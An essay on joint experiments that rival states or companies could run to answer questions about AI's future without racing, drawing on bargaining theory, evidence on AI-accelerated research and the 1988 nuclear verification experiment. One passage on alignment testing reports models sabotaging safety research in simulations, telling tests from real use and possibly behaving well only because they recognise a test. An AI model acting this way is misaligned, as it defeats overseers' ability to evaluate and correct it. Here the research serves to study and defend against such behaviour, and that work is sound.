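# Joint experiments on AI as an alternative to learning by racing

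## Why rivals learn about AI by racing, and what a joint experiment would replace

A joint experiment on AI is a test that rivals design and observe together, having agreed in advance how to interpret the results. The rivals may be states, such as the United States and China, or competing companies. They disagree partly over trajectory questions, meaning factual questions about AI's future that none of them can yet answer, such as how fast AI systems will improve, or whether the methods that control today's systems will work on much more capable ones. At present, rivals learn the answers by racing to build more capable systems. Supporters of joint experiments hope to get some of the answers earlier and more safely, with results that every party believes.

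Suppose two states could each build very advanced AI, but neither government knows whether such systems would be uncontrollable or safe. Both would accept strict limits if the systems turned out to be uncontrollable, because a disaster would hit them both, but would refuse limits if the systems turned out to be safe, because they would be giving up a great deal for no protection.

Recent game theory suggests that this sketch is realistic. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries competing to build AI that can stand in for people at most tasks. The countries race whenever the expected gain from speeding up exceeds the danger it creates for both. When the danger is larger, mutual restraint can last, provided each country expects it of the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues,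 2026) finds a similar threshold for a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), which depends on how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be. Both results depend on a quantity that nobody has measured. Roussel and colleagues had to assume a risk of catastrophe in a race, and chose 15 percent based on expert surveys.

### Why costly competition happens at all

The usual account of why rivals fail to settle comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) began by asking why governments go to war at all. War is expensive, so two governments ought to prefer almost any treaty that gives them what they could expect from fighting and spares them the expense.

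He treats war as a costly lottery. State A wins with probability p, and the winner takes the whole of a disputed good, worth 1. Fighting costs A an amount a and B an amount b, so war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A prefers any share above p − a to fighting, and B prefers any split that leaves A with less than p + b. The splits that give A between p − a and p + b form the bargaining range, the set of agreements that every party prefers to continued competition. The range is never empty as long as fighting costs something, the good is divisible and neither side likes gambling for its own sake.

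In Fearon's example, two players can agree to split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

Fearon finds two explanations for why even rational governments fight. He allows a third, that some goods are impossible to divide, but thinks it rarely matters because states can usually add side payments. The first explanation is that one party has private information, which its rivals lack, and a motive to lie about it. Suppose that both players in the $100 game feel sure of winning. Each now demands at least $80, so no split satisfies both. Something close to this happened in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at 50 percent if it attacked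 at once, so the two estimates added up to well over 100 percent. Japan had better spies, and it knew better than anyone how much its own army had improved.

Telling the other side does not easily solve this problem. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Berlin had already dismissed such warnings as bluster, because Russia had reason to make them whether or not it meant to fight.

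The other explanation is a commitment problem. Two states may both prefer a bargain to war and still fail to reach one, because one of them would later gain by breaking the bargain and nobody could stop it.

Much of this argument about war also applies to a race to build AI. Racing costs money and, more importantly, reduces safety, so there should be agreements that both sides would prefer. The analogy is imperfect because, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) argue in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, it is doubtful that the prize can be treated as divisible when winning might shift power so suddenly. But we can still ask, as Fearon did about war, what keeps the two sides from reaching a deal if racing is bad for both.

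### Why shared ignorance should not block a deal

Shared uncertainty is uncertainty about a fact that no party knows yet. It is easy to confuse with private information. An unreleased model's score on a hacking test is private information, which its developer could in principle reveal. Whether today's safety methods will work on the systems of five years from now is shared uncertainty, so no one can reveal or hide the answer.

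Only the first of Fearon's explanations, private information, is about knowledge, and it requires one side to know something the other does not. A commitment problem can arise even when nothing is hidden. Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that two rational parties with the same information should reach the same beliefs, in which case they will also agree on what the race is worth. On his reasoning, then, shared uncertainty seems to add no obstacle of its own.

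Suppose a race leaves each state 100 points worse off if AI is uncontrollable and 20 points better off if it is safe, while limits leave both at zero. If both governments put the chance of uncontrollable AI at 50 percent, racing has an expected value of −40 for each, and they sign a treaty. If both put it at 10 percent, racing is worth +8, and neither wants one. They prefer limits when the probability is above one in six. Both may be wrong about the probability and want to know more, but as long as they share the same estimate, they want the same policy. Where the benefits of a treaty fall unevenly, they can divide the expected gains much as Fearon's players divide the $100.

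This is a problem for anyone who wants to fix the AI race with experiments, because removing shared uncertainty will not produce agreement if the uncertainty was not blocking it. But the problem rests on some assumptions, most of which look doubtful for AI.

### Why it may block one all the same

The most doubtful assumption is that the parties start from the same beliefs. Even AI researchers, who read roughly the same papers, disagree about the risk. In the surveys that Roussel and colleagues draw on, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to a disaster on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Suppose one government in the example puts the probability of uncontrollable AI at 30 percent and the other puts it at 2 percent. Racing is then worth −16 to the worried government and +17.6 to the confident one. The worried government would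 pay at most 16 for its rival's restraint, and the rival would want at least 17.6, so they could not agree on a price even though neither is hiding information.

Theorists disagree about whether this counts as an explanation. Fearon attributes it to the limits of human reasoning, because the world is complicated and analysts with the same facts reach different conclusions. In 2004, the political scientists Alastair Smith and Allan Stam went further and built a model in which two nations simply start with different beliefs about who would win a war. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, objected that this explains very little, and compared it to the claim that nations fight because they like to. They argued that if the beliefs differ because of education and experience, the nations have different information, and theorists should model it that way. Smith and Stam (2006)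 stood by their model. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation for War*, later defended the related idea that wars start when both sides are optimistic, provided the theorist specifies how that optimism leads to fighting.

The most useful part of this debate for someone designing an experiment is Fey and Ramsay's small example of how learning the same fact can widen a disagreement. Two countries, A and B, watch a new weapon being used in another war and estimate whether A would beat B. There are six equally likely states of the world, and A wins in states 1 and 2. The true state is 2. Because the countries have different histories and advisers, A has narrowed the possibilities to states 2 and 6, and B to states 2, 5 and 6. A therefore puts its chance of winning at one in two, and B puts A's chance at one in three. Then both learn that state 6 is false. A is now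 certain it would win, while B puts A's chance at one in two. Both have reasoned correctly, but the gap between their estimates has grown from a sixth to a half.

The gap can last because each country draws on background that the other lacks, and neither can see what the other has concluded. Fey and Ramsay point out that rational parties who began with the same beliefs must agree once their conclusions are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Rivals therefore need to see a test result together, not just see the same result, and to agree beforehand on what each possible result would mean. If Smith and Stam are right that the rivals' differences come from more than information, that prior agreement matters even more.

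A government may also refuse to sign a treaty until it knows what it would be giving up. At a shared estimate of 50 percent, limits (worth 0) beat racing (worth −40), but a government that could learn the truth before choosing would do better than either, with 10 points on average. A treaty that is hard to leave removes that option. Ignorance can also make agreement easier. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that AI developers may find it easier to agree now, while they cannot tell whom a given arrangement would favour, and quotes a 1989 observation that negotiators who do not know the range of possible deals tend to explore it, while better-informed ones hold to their positions. Uncertainty about who will come out ahead probably helps the parties agree, while uncertainty about whether there is any danger probably makes agreement harder. An experimenter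 would therefore want to reveal the danger without revealing who would come out ahead, which may be hard to arrange.

Governments could get around the problem by signing now, on terms that depend on what is learned later, but such terms are hard to draft. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed treaties ranging from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none with criteria for its own end. Most set out what happens when a member wants to leave. A condition for lifting limits on AI would have to track the real danger and also be unambiguous, and these two aims generally conflict. A fixed date, for example, is clear but unrelated to the danger. Expert consensus would track the danger more closely, but governments may dispute what the experts have agreed, or weigh the risks differently. Even a clear condition needs evidence that all signatories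 trust. Finke's recommendation postpones the drafting problem by having the signatories set up a new organisation at the start, which would specify the conditions after a fixed period.

States also race because they hope to learn first. A state that discovers on its own that advanced AI is controllable can press ahead while its rival hesitates. Its discovery also turns shared uncertainty into private information. The rivals then face the same problem as in 1904, because one side knows something the other does not and has reasons to mislead it.

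Bargainers can delay agreement even when neither has private information. *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz, 2004) studies two bargainers who each think their own position is the stronger one. They wait when their beliefs are open to change and each expects events to persuade the other. If their beliefs are firm, they settle at once despite their optimism, because neither has any hope of changing the other's mind. In the model, those who wait settle once learning has slowed, well before their beliefs have converged, and on a date both could have worked out at the start. By the same logic, a government worried about AI waits for an alarming incident while a confident one waits for another harmless year, each sure that events will support its position. A promised experiment could become one more thing to wait for, but it might still shorten the overall delay if it packed several years of learning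 into a few months.

A joint experiment helps most with the first two of these obstacles, different beliefs and unknown stakes. It also helps with drafting, because a treaty can refer to a specified result instead of using a phrase like "once AI is safe". It ends the contest to learn first only on the question it tests, and only if no party runs its own version privately.

A joint experiment would leave the commitment problem largely in place, since an unenforceable promise would be about as weak afterward as before. The exception is if the result is alarming enough. The model of Abraham and colleagues implies that neither country would then gain by speeding up alone, so restraint would no longer depend on punishment, though it would still depend on trust that the other side will hold back. An experiment on safety methods also would not show how many chips a rival has stockpiled.

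### What counts as a joint experiment

Competitive revelation means learning the answer to a trajectory question from rivals' race to build and deploy systems. One company trains a larger model and releases it, the others see what it can do, and everyone revises their guesses and their budgets. This does produce knowledge, but only after somebody has built the system. If such systems turn out to be uncontrollable, that is late to find out. Much of the detail also stays with the builder. Similarly, in models of war where states bargain as they fight, each side learns its real prospects from the battles.

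In a joint experiment, rivals design and observe the test together and agree on how to interpret the results. This distinguishes it from several similar practices. The simplest is one-sided disclosure, as when a company publishes safety tests of its own model. Its rivals choose neither the test nor how to interpret the results, and they have Fearon's reasons for doubting the report. If the company lets a rival write the questions but runs the test in private, the case is borderline, but it is still disclosure because the rival has to take the answers on trust.

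In an exchange of reports, each party tests its own systems and shares its findings with the other. This comes close to a joint experiment if both follow the same protocol and hand over their raw records. It counts as one only if each party can watch or repeat the other's test; if neither can, they have only made separate disclosures in the same format.

Inspection uncovers something one party already knows, while a joint experiment investigates something no party knows. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to restrict the scale of AI training and some dangerous research. It centres on verification because the parties do not trust one another. An inspector under such a treaty would check whether a state has kept its promise, which that state already knows. The Open Skies Treaty is a borderline case. Its members conduct unarmed surveillance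 flights over one another's territory with standardised sensors, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives this as an example of rivals reducing uncertainty. The agreed instruments make the flights resemble an experiment, but they belong with inspection because they reveal private information, such as where a country keeps its tanks.

Joint production means building a technology together in order to have it. Torges considers a version in which developers merge their efforts into one AI system so that they never have two that might come into conflict. Joint production is the hardest arrangement to distinguish from a joint experiment, especially in a shared laboratory, a standing institution owned by several parties that trains or studies AI models itself. Suppose such a laboratory trains a frontier model (a model at or near the highest capability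 reached so far) to find out whether its staff can control it. This is an experiment while the owners only study the model, but it becomes production once any of them puts the model to use, even if the computers and staff stay the same. A shared evaluation, a joint experiment on a model that already exists, mostly avoids this ambiguity, but it can't examine models that nobody has built yet.

### The argument in five premises

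The two governments that put the risk at 30 percent and 2 percent could not agree on limits at any price. They could instead agree to hold a test first, then adopt limits if it shows AI to be uncontrollable and carry on freely if it does not. The worried government would then expect 14 points, up from −16 under racing, and the confident one would expect 19.6, up from 17.6. Both should sign, even though neither has changed its estimate of the risk.

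The confident government gains only 2 points, however, so a modest leak of its secrets or a few months' lost lead would be enough to make it refuse. The sum also takes for granted a perfect test that costs nothing, that both sides believe, and that leaves the race exactly where it was. In practice, the claim that rivals would do better to test together than to race for the answer needs five premises:

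1. An experiment short of a race can answer the question. Some test on systems that exist, or that the parties could build safely, has to be informative about systems that nobody has built.

2. Rivals will believe the result. They have to trust the instruments and one another's conduct, as American and Soviet scientists set out to do when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in 1988.

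3. Running the experiment will not leak what the parties guard, whether that is military secrets, trade secrets or the know-how to build the very system under test.

4. The parties will hold back meanwhile. If either keeps racing during the test, the answer may come too late to matter.

5. The answer will make agreement easier. An alarming result might do so. A reassuring one, or one that shows how much a lead is worth, could leave both sides keener to race than they were before.

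## Which questions about AI's future an experiment can answer

Rivals can answer a question about AI without racing only if the question meets three criteria.

The parties must be able to answer the question using models weaker than the best ones, or using a new model before it is deployed. If they could get the answer only by building and deploying the most capable system in the world, they would have to race in order to run the experiment.

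The answer must also hold for every party's systems. If one company's model lies under pressure because of a quirk in its training data, rivals learn little about their own models. All the companies learn something if the experiment shows that almost every model trained by a common method lies under pressure.

Finally, the parties must be able to say beforehand which result would change their policy. Fey and Ramsay's two countries disagreed more after learning the same fact, and agreeing in advance how to interpret a result is the main protection against that. If neither government can name a result that would change its policy, there is little reason to pay for the test.

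The table gives a rough verdict on five questions that rivals might want to settle.

| Question | Answerable below the frontier or before deployment? | Same answer for every party? | Can the parties name a decisive result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do larger training runs keep paying off? | Yes, for sizes close to those tested | Mostly | Yes, for a fixed test |
| How much does AI speed up AI research? | Largely | Roughly, given similar models and computing power | Yes |
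| Do alignment methods survive greater capability? | Only in part | Where the parties use similar methods | Yes for failure, hardly for success |
| Does a model give real help with weapons or cyberattacks? | Yes, before release | Only for models of similar ability | Yes |
| What does wide deployment do to an economy? | No | No | Hardly |

### Questions that an experiment can at least partly answer

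Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it gets rewards for doing things like solving science problems or writing working code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss tends to fall smoothly as developers add computing power and data, so researchers can train a few small models, fit a curve to their losses and predict the loss of a bigger one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

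Two rivals could run a joint experiment quite cheaply. They might train models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power, each write down a prediction of how a model trained with 1,000 units will perform, and then train that model to see who was right.

The question is about what models can do, and loss is only a partial guide to that. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining although almost three years separated them. A joint experiment on pretraining alone would have suggested that AI was not improving during years when it improved greatly, so the parties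 would need to test reinforcement learning as well.

An alignment test checks whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models each act as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, and watched for sabotage of safety research. Rivals could easily run a test like this together on an existing model. But they want to know how later models will behave, and a more capable model may behave well only because it recognises the test. Souly and Kirk's team also measured whether their models could tell a test from real use. Girit, Hariharan and Shor compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found, as reported in METR's *Notes*, that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds of test apart, often because the setting looks fake.

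A good result therefore becomes less informative as models improve, but a bad result stays informative because a method that fails on a weaker model will probably also fail on a stronger one. The parties could plant a hidden bad habit in each of a series of increasingly capable models, then ask a team that doesn't know what the habit is to find and remove it. They could agree in advance to treat a falling success rate as a warning. If the team always succeeds, the confident government will say the matter is settled, and the worried one will say the models were too weak.

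Help with weapons or cyberattacks is the easiest of the five to test. Researchers split novices at random into two groups, give one group the model and the other only ordinary internet access, and compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. Researchers have already run a randomised trial of AI in biology, and the same METR collection includes Luca Righetti's lessons from it. A developer can run such a trial before release, and rivals can agree on a threshold, such as a doubling of the share of novices who finish. The result applies to only one model, so to make it useful to everyone, the parties would have to link it to scores on a test that any model can take, and assume that models with similar scores give similar help. Government institutes from several countries already test released models together.

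### Why nobody can test wide deployment in advance

Suppose one accounting firm in a city gets an AI system that does half its work. The firm cuts its prices, takes customers from other firms and keeps its staff busy. If every firm gets the same system, none takes customers from the others, prices fall, and many accountants may be looking for new work at once. Researchers running a trial in the first firm would find that AI protects jobs. Even if they did everything right, that finding could be wrong for the whole city.

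A bigger trial reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If a whole town adopts AI, its workers can still find jobs in the next town, and its firms can still sell to places that have not changed. Only deployment across a whole economy shows the full effect, and by then it is too late to use the result to decide whether to deploy. The effect would also differ between countries with different industries, labour laws and welfare systems, and economists would probably argue for years about how much of a change in wages was due to AI.

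Experiments are better at answering narrower questions. Researchers can measure how much faster programmers or nurses work with a given AI system, and both governments would learn something from the results, as long as neither mistook them for a forecast of unemployment.

### Why results from small models may not carry over

Joint experiments on systems that don't exist yet have to use smaller or weaker stand-ins, and the results may not extend to the real systems. Some training techniques only work in models of a certain size. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says that much of the progress in training methods may depend on such techniques, in which case researchers who cannot train larger models would improve their methods much more slowly. Conversely, a trick that halves the cost of training a small model may do nothing for a large one. In a public contest called the NanoGPT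 speedrun, for example, people compete to train a language model with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as fast as possible. A model that small is cheap to study, but the largest models are thousands of times bigger.

Another difficulty is that steady improvement on the individual steps of a task can look like a sudden jump on the whole task. If a task has 20 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will finish the task about 1 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step it will finish 12 percent of the time, and at 98 percent, two thirds of the time. A researcher who tested only the weakest model on the full task would conclude that it was hopeless. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which level of loss.

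A small model that never deceives its overseers may be unable to, so its honesty in a safety test is not evidence that a model able to lie undetected would also be honest.

Rivals can reduce these problems by testing at several sizes and recording a prediction for each size before they try it. If the predictions hold over a hundredfold range of computing power, it is reasonable to trust them for the next tenfold increase, but much less reasonable to trust them for the next thousandfold increase.

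### What developers' own data show about research speed

The question of research speed deserves the most attention because, if AI speeds up the research that improves it, the improved AI may speed up research further. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace this process through international coordination. The think tank IFP assessed their argument and found evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but found that how much automation would accelerate AI's capabilities is much less well understood.

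The most thorough study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

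Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be of little use for judging research with unclear goals.

The cause is even harder to establish than the speed. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but it had no comparison group of Anthropic researchers working without AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is below half. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so a company has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, but doubling labour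 alone would multiply it by only about 1.46. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli's argument concerns the computing power used to run experiments.

AI progress can also speed up for other reasons. The research group Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of capability accelerated around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. That acceleration coincided with a change in how people trained and ran models, and could have happened without AI doing any of the research.

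A rival could do little to check METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would most want to see before predicting further acceleration. Even METR, which saw the redacted evidence, says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

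Anthropic's reports show why access matters. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR (2026) found that an earlier report, from February, had counted a missing answer as a negative one when summarising a staff survey on AI use. The error was small, but readers outside the company had no way to find it.

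OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents complete, without further help, the research tasks that staff give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Results varied by type of task, with agents succeeding 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but failing 75 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

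These rates depend on which tasks people choose to delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed, so better models and better choices by staff could both explain the rise. The same article reports that Anthropic's Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. That figure is based partly on Claude's own ratings, and "leading" a piece of work is not the same as finishing a delegated task, so comparing the two companies' numbers can't show which is ahead.

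A completion rate also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Kwa (2026) tries to estimate this from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and infers that each researcher's output had more than doubled. The inference assumes that the new code is as good as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR dispute his modelling.

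The third body of evidence is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, which its chief scientist published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, so a drop that used to take a year now takes about seven weeks. A forecast made in January by extending the old trend would have been badly wrong by the spring.

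Ordinary human research, rather than AI, may explain the break in the curve. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then applied two years of such research all at once. If so, the break reflects one company's schedule, and its rivals can learn little from it about what to expect. Mowshowitz also passes on the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

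That test set comes from OpenAI's own code, so a rival cannot repeat the measurement. Anthropic has since published its own loss curve, but scores from different companies are hard to compare because, as Mowshowitz explains, they vary with the training data and with how each model splits text into pieces. Pachocki wants loss to become a shared measure, with developers agreeing not to pass certain levels until they can monitor their models well enough. They would need a common test set that no company had trained on.

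All three bodies of evidence point towards faster progress, and I think it would be a mistake to dismiss them. But each depends on data that one developer collected and controls, and none includes a comparison group.

### An illustrative joint trial

A joint trial could supply the missing comparison. The one described here is an illustration, with invented numbers, and nobody has run it.

Two rivals recruit 20 small teams of AI researchers, match them in pairs by experience, and toss a coin to decide which team in each pair may use AI. Every team gets the same computing power for its experiments and the same program for training a small language model. At the start, the program needs 1,000 units of computing power to bring the model to an agreed test score. Each team tries to improve the training method until the model reaches that score with 500 units, and the rivals measure how long this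 takes. If the teams with AI take 3 months on average and the teams without it take 12, AI has made the research four times as fast.

Giving the teams equal computing power answers Tadepalli's objection, because the teams with AI then cannot succeed because of a larger computing budget for experiments. In his model, a fourfold speed-up with computing power held fixed means AI has multiplied the teams' effective labour about twelvefold. The parties would still have to decide whether the computing power that runs the AI assistants counts towards the budget. The amount is not trivial, since OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day.

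The parties could compare the teams after three months instead of waiting a year. By then, if progress is steady, the teams without AI will have cut the computing power they need by about 16 percent, and the teams with AI will have cut it by half.

A fourfold speed-up would not by itself show that a rapid feedback loop is under way, because research could then stay at that pace. For a loop, each improvement in AI has to speed up research by more than the next improvement gets harder to find. If research runs g times as fast when the assistants are models trained with twice the effective computing power, and each halving takes h times as much work as the last, then each halving takes h/g times as long as the one before.

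If g is 2 and h is 1.5, successive halvings take 3, 2.25, 1.7 months and so on. Even an endless series would take only 12 months in total, so something outside the model, such as a physical limit, would have to stop the halvings. If g is 1.2 and h is still 1.5, the halvings take 3, 3.75 and 4.7 months. Progress slows, even though the research is still much faster than it would be without AI.

The parties can estimate g by giving different teams assistants from different generations, and h by timing several halvings in a row. They might agree beforehand to count g above h, across three generations of assistants, as evidence for a rapid loop, and g below h as evidence against it. They should also agree on what to do if they cannot tell from the data which is larger.

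Anthropic's safety policy shows how much the wording matters. Its threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute this to AI. METR calculated from the private August report that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had passed the mark for dramatic acceleration. In early November, Anthropic had said in a securities filing only that it might soon meet that threshold. It amended the filing on November 10 to say that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected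 from future models. Two rival governments would need a much more exact rule, since even a company and the reviewer it chose can differ over this one.

### What the trial would miss

Ten pairs of teams can detect a large effect but not a small one. If the times of equally skilled teams typically vary by a factor of about 1.6, a measured speed-up of four would have a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2.5 to 6.4, which is enough to show that AI helps a great deal. But the feedback loop depends on whether g exceeds h, and in the example they differ by only a third. Detecting that difference would take dozens of pairs, and skilled AI researchers are scarce.

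The trial also measures only one kind of progress, reaching the same score with less computing power. Reasoning models were a different kind of advance, because they let developers get better results from models whose pretraining had barely changed. A fixed score can also mislead. According to the METR collection, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in one well-known benchmark. OpenAI's researchers still complain about their agents' judgement, which matters more when nobody has set the agents a goal.

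Bottlenecks may appear only at a larger scale. Davidson thinks the recent doubling of speed at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power will hold research back, but he expects that a shortage could still do so later. Teams working on a small model can run many experiments in a day, while a company testing an idea at full size may wait weeks for one result. The trial would probably overstate the speed-up for full-size tests.

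A joint trial could understate the acceleration from AI if it used only public models, because companies have stronger ones internally. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models to Anthropic's data raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. But each party would have reasons to lend a model weaker than its best, and the other would want proof of which model its teams were getting.

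## How rivals come to believe the same result: the 1988 nuclear test experiment

A joint experiment achieves little if the rivals do not believe its result. The closest precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other side's test site. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites it as evidence that adversaries can develop verification tools together while competing over weapons. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for the same ambition in AI.

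The experiment shows what it took for two rivals to accept the same measurements, and how much they still disagreed about afterwards. It can't show whether an experiment can answer a question about a technology's future, because it tested ways of measuring the power of bombs, and each host already had a good idea of how powerful its own bomb would be.

### A limit that neither side trusted the other to keep

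In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they would respect the limit from 1976, but the US Senate did not ratify the treaty, and each side accused the other of cheating. American scientists interviewed in Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996) said about 160 such accusations were on file in Geneva by the late 1980s.

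Part of the problem was that, to judge the size of a distant explosion, seismologists need records of other explosions of known size at the same site. Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* describes the treaty's plan for exchanging data on such "calibration tests". But the exchange was due only on ratification, as van der Vink and Paine (1993) explain in *The Politics of Verification*, and some senators would not ratify because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests. The two countries finally exchanged the data in June 1988, 12 years after they began observing the limit.

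### Why a formula from Nevada overstated Soviet tests

American seismologists estimated an explosion's power, or yield, in two steps. They first measured its P waves, which travel through the Earth much as sound does and arrive before other seismic waves. Each station's reading gave a magnitude:

m = log(a/T) + C

Here a is the largest ground movement in the first few seconds, T is the time the wave takes to complete one cycle, and C corrects for distance. The seismologists then averaged the magnitudes and converted the average into a yield of q kilotons, using a formula fitted to past explosions:

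m = A + B log q + bias

The values of A and B came from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep under both sites is hot and absorbs much of a wave's energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, absorbs much less. The same bomb therefore produces stronger distant waves in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, and the bias term has to correct for the difference.

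American scientists had known about this problem since the mid-1960s. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton bomb, Longshot, on an Alaskan island where the rock also absorbs little energy. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

The government classified its values of A and B, but an example with invented numbers shows how much the correction matters. Suppose B is 0.8 and an explosion in Kazakhstan registers 0.3 higher on the magnitude scale than the same explosion in Nevada. Without a correction, the formula overestimates the yield in Kazakhstan by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.8), or 2.37, so a legal 150-kiloton test appears to be 356 kilotons. With half the proper correction, it still appears to be 231 kilotons.

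The United States used roughly half the best estimate of the correction. In 1977 the scientists advising the Air Force's monitoring agency agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction, but they chose a low figure to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. This reduced the risk of missing an illegal test but made legal tests more likely to look illegal. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine report that with the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, but random error would explain the excess.

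### How officials misread the margin of error

The government said its seismic estimates were accurate to within a factor of two. This meant that if a test's true yield was 150 kilotons, 95 percent of estimates would fall between 75 and 300. In 1987 a Pentagon official told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might really be as large as 300, twice the legal limit.

Lamb (1988) calculates in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* that a 300-kiloton explosion had only one chance in 40 of appearing to be 150 kilotons or less, and that the chance of two such explosions both doing so was one in 1,600. A 300-kiloton test was just as likely to appear larger than 600 kilotons, so a government planning to cheat could not count on measurement errors to hide it.

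These odds apply only to random error. A wrong bias correction shifts every estimate in the same direction, and more tests of the same kind do not average it out, which is why the calibration data mattered so much. Random error is easier to reduce, because seismologists can combine different kinds of waves. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is:

F = e^((ln K)/√Z)

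Three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of two are accurate to within a factor of about 1.5 when combined. Lamb estimated that the best seismic methods were accurate to within a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 using only stations outside the Soviet Union and no calibration, and to within a factor of 1.3 once scientists had calibrated the Soviet site.

### The method the Americans preferred

The Reagan administration wanted to replace distant seismic readings with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments record how fast it shortens. A more powerful bomb produces a faster shock wave.

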